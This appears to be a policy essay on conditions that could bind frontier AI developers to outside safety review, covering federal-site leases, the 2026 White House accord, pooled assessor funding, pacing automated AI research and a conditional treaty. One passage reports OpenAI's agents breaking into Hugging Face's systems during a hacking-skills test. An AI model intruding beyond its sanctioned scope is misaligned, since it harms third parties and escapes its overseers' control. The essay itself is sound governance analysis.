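Power is probably the most valuable thing on this list that governments influence, because a large data center can wait years for a grid connection. But utilities, state regulators and regional grid operators share control over these connections, so a developer that dislikes one state's terms can try another. It can also generate its own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

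One advantage of export licenses is that a single department issues them. The Commerce Department could license chips for a data center in the Persian Gulf on condition that an outside body evaluates the models trained there. This would not affect data centers in the United States, but it would make it harder for a developer to escape American rules by moving abroad.

Government contracts offer limited leverage over frontier developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four companies with the largest capital budgets together spend that much on capital projects in about two and a half hours. A contract also brings prestige and further business, but a military customer may care more about getting a model quickly than about having someone else review it.

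Cloud companies could enforce the conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals for them to verify customers' identities, report how much compute each customer uses and refuse to serve developers that lack a license. This would work best on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power. It would have little effect on Google, which owns its data centers and designs its own chips. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would be delaying companies they partly own.

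A developer sometimes needs legal consent, which money cannot replace. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object on terms that included a safety committee with power to halt the release of a model. This may be the strictest review condition that a frontier developer has accepted. But the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors, and regulators cannot count on a company restructuring when they want to impose conditions on it.

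### The 2025 order on federal sites

The closest precedent for review by a shared outside body is *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Biden issued on January 14, in his last week in office. In it, he told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on their land that companies could lease for frontier data centers. The government offered companies land and quick federal permitting, but no money. Companies would pay market rent, build the data centers themselves and cover the government's costs for environmental reviews.

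Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and how they would keep it secure. Any company that owned or operated a frontier data center there would have to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department. The memorandum was meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models that anyone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so that the government could assess their risks. Companies would also have to cooperate in recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security. The departments had to include these terms in leases only as far as they judged them consistent with their legal powers and the public interest.

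This was a true condition, since a company that refused to sign would not get the lease. The institute would also have been a shared body, serving every site. Its review was advisory, though. Companies had to cooperate with evaluations, but the terms gave the institute no power to stop a model that did badly.

The terms had two other weaknesses. They bound only the data center's owner or operator, so a developer renting it from a cloud company would have had no obligations unless the cloud company passed the condition on. A developer could also avoid an evaluation by keeping its most worrying model at another site.

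Some developers were already doing part of what the order required. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements with the institute in August 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the American and British institutes jointly tested a model from each company before release. As with the highway planning condition, this similarity to existing practice should have made the requirement easier to accept.

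Whether a developer would have accepted depends mainly on how much time the federal site would save. Suppose a data center would earn $4 billion a year after costs. If federal land lets the company open it six months sooner than a private site would, the lease is worth about $2 billion. That is more than the $1.5 billion cost of a 45-day review in the earlier example, so the company should sign. If the lease saves only one month, it is worth about $330 million and the company should refuse. The order set no waiting period before release, so its terms would have cost much less than $1.5 billion.

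Enforcing the lease would have been harder than getting a company to sign it. Once a developer had put billions of dollars of equipment on a military base, the government would have been very unlikely to evict it over a missed evaluation, especially if the armed forces used its models. A threat to charge extra rent for every month without an evaluation would have been more believable.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before anyone could test any of this. He did so in one sentence of a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The Energy Department announced its choice of four sites the next day. Like the old order, the new one offers developers federal land. It adds the prospect of loans, grants and tax incentives, but drops the old order's terms on evaluating models.

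The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by criticizing the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order had required companies to match their hourly electricity use with new clean power. The evaluation term may have been dropped because it was in the same order as requirements the new administration disliked more. A funder that wants a review condition to survive a change of government should keep it separate from unrelated demands.

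### From voluntary review to the White House accord

The Trump administration returned to the subject within a year, when the president signed an order on June 2, 2026, that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release, PPC Land reported. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

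A review before release comes too late for some risks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had not yet released all the models it was testing, so a review triggered by release would not have covered the unreleased ones. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI would not have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

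Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such problems earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

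Under these pledges, each company can decide what the evaluators see and can end their access, and nobody outside has anything to withhold if it does. The pledges might still matter more than a weak condition, because an evaluator with good access can learn things that an outside inspector would miss. It would help if the companies published the contracts, including the terms on who can end them and whether the evaluators may speak publicly afterwards.

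On September 29, the White House announced a broader pledge, an accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration was also considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to frontier developers, did not sign.

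A White House task force now oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on December 3 to set dates. A report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord "nonbinding".

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the accord's dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim to" have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

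A company could meet all these deadlines before its auditor had examined a single model. The 1962 highway act had a similar deadline, which areas could meet by starting to plan. The public would learn more if the task force added a later deadline for each auditor to test one model and publish the results.

The accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, which gives auditors the same reason to be lenient that review boards have when recipients choose and pay them.

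### Paying assessors from a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already proposed a way to deal with this conflict of interest. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The paper cites the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

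An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set standards for assessors, move them to another company after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could provide the initial funding.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that a large company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would pay $10 million to $50 million. If all of the $725 billion that the four largest spenders plan for 2026 counted, they would owe about $360 million in total. But capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute and might owe little. A charge on the cost of compute, whether rented or owned, would be fairer.

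The fund would make the assessors more independent, but it would not make anyone act on their findings. A company could pay its share, read a damning report and release the model anyway. The accord of September 2026 does not use a common fund to choose its auditors, but the six companies could adopt one by sending the fees to an independent nonprofit and letting it assign an auditor to each of them. This would change the auditors' incentives but little else about the accord.

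### Pacing automated AI research

Other proposals concern AI systems that do AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" the automation of AI development. IFP then examined what pacing could mean in practice.

The paper proposes an if-then rule. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed such a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to making AI safer, strengthening society's defenses or putting existing AI to use. The paper does not claim that any company should do this now, but it calls for the government to prepare.

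The thresholds would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and staff who work inside AI companies. Its staffing plan of 184 people comes to about $457,000 per person, including equipment and other costs. CAISI could also pay developers for priority safety work, for example by subsidizing compute for teams that study how to keep AI under control.

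This is the part of the plan closest to a funding condition. A company might have to accept CAISI's evaluators to get the subsidy. But large developers can pay for their own safety research, so they would accept only if the terms were light. IFP does not specify what the incentives for following the if-then rule would be or who would withdraw them. Without those details, a company that crossed a threshold would have no more reason to stop than one that broke a pledge.

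A company would also hesitate to slow down unless it could check that its rivals had. Possible methods include metering a data center's power use to infer what it is doing, and rerunning a small sample of its computations as a spot check. IFP cites an optimistic estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on these methods. The paper therefore proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to build prototypes and run contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements, much as a review board could be tested with planted cases.

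### A treaty and a network of national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose the strictest review, a conditional AI safety treaty. Countries that signed would require audits of every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. National AI safety institutes would test the models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development paused.

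The treaty would make the institutes' review binding by law rather than through a funding condition. Developers might still avoid it by moving to a country outside the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues think the United States and China would both have to join for the treaty to work. They consider trade one of the most promising incentives for other countries to join. In one version they review, countries could get certified only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

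Some of the institutions already exist. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed an international network of AI institutes in November 2024, and the joint American and British tests showed that two institutes could work on the same model. But security rules may let an institute get deep access only to models that companies develop in its own country. Institutes elsewhere would then have to accept its results, much as hospitals do under a reliance agreement.

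Such an agreement would save a lot of work. Suppose six companies each develop four major models a year, and a thorough evaluation takes 12 person-months. One institute could do all 24 evaluations with 24 full-time evaluators, but ten institutes each doing all of them would need 240. The agreement would have to settle which institute leads on each model, what the others may ask for, and who tells them about a dangerous result. An institute in a country that hopes to attract AI companies might be lenient, so the others should repeat a few evaluations each year as a check.

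Testing methods limit what any institute can promise. Britain's AI Security Institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can alter the results. A treaty that lets a model proceed only if it passes would therefore rest on tests that experts do not fully trust. For now, it would be easier to write a condition that requires developers to give the institute access, for instance to the finished model and its safety records 30 days before release.

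Governments remain far from such a treaty. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks on AI, but not to audit each other's developers. IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance.

### Which of these are conditions

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What a developer loses by refusing | Who has agreed, as of December 2026 | Type |
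|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal-sites order (January 2025) | AI Safety Institute | A lease on federal land | Nobody; revoked in July 2025 | Condition |
| Conditional treaty (March 2025) | National institutes and accredited auditors | Permission to continue development | A proposal by researchers | Law |
| Pooled fund (July 2025) | Assessors the fund chooses | Nothing | A proposal; the accord uses another method | Pledge |
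| Pre-release review (June 2026) | Federal government | Nothing | The administration; taking part is voluntary | Pledge |
| Pacing plan (2026) | CAISI, under its own guidelines | Undecided incentives | A think tank's proposal | Mixed |
| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Outsiders working in the company | Nothing | Anthropic, with a matching promise from OpenAI | Pledge |
| White House accord (September 2026) | An auditor the company hires, and a board committee | Nothing | Six companies | Pledge |

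Only the revoked order made a developer's access to something depend on review by an outside body. Several bills in Congress would set requirements by law instead. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

### Objections

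Critics of stricter review warn that development will move abroad or that Chinese companies will catch up. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly available models trail the American frontier by about eight months. A 60-day review would use up a quarter of that lead if all other work stopped. But a company can start on its next model while evaluators test the last one, so the delays need not add up. Moving abroad is also slow, because a developer would need chips, electricity and staff in the new country, and the chips may need an export license. These objections are much stronger against pacing, which is meant to slow some research, than against giving evaluators access.

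Review may also entrench the largest companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of a $50 million start-up. Fees that rise with a developer's spending reduce this problem, as does exempting small models. The 2025 order tried to help smaller companies more directly. It required site operators to plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups, and told the departments to choose at least one group of small or medium-sized firms if a qualified group applied.

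Capture is harder to prevent, because the people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Koivula and Tlaie mention assessors who still own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Rules on shareholdings, a waiting period before changing jobs and regular rotation would help, though strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. An administration could also misuse a review body by threatening a bad evaluation to punish a company that criticized it. Published criteria and a right to appeal to people outside the government would make this harder to hide.

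Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to an agreement to slow development than to jointly funded safety audits. Rivals can argue that sharing the cost of audits improves their products, but competition law normally forbids them from agreeing to develop products more slowly, whatever their motive. They could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a slowdown, but its answer would not stop customers from suing. Congress could pass an exemption, or the government could set the pace itself so that the companies did not have to agree on one.

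The shortage of evaluators may be easier to fix than it sounds. By the earlier estimate, 24 people could evaluate 24 major models a year, and putting five evaluators inside each of six companies would take 30. Both numbers are small next to the 184 staff in IFP's plan for CAISI. The difficulty is hiring people with the right skills when AI companies can pay them far more. The same few experts would also have to do the research that makes the tests more reliable.

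### Whether review bodies could appear quickly

Some conditions that helped earlier review bodies form quickly already exist. Developers have safety policies and staff who know how to work with evaluators. There are also national institutes and private testing groups, and the 2024 agreements could serve as a template. The accord sets dates and brings most of the leading American developers together, as the Paris conference of 1947 did for European governments.

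The earlier deadlines had force because states in the 1960s stood to lose their highway money, but the six signatories of the accord lose no chips, land, power or money if they miss a date. The reviewers also lack an assured income. CAISI depends on what Congress gives it each year, and the accord's auditors depend on fees from their clients.

Under the July 2025 order, the Commerce Department could supply part of this by attaching an evaluation term to the loans, grants and tax incentives it offers for data centers. It would need to check that the law behind each program allowed such a term. The companies with the most cash would be the most likely to refuse this support, so the term would mostly bind smaller developers and the cloud companies that borrow to build. The term would affect the largest developers more if it also applied to federal land, faster permits and export licenses, and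 covered all of a company's frontier models wherever the company trained them.
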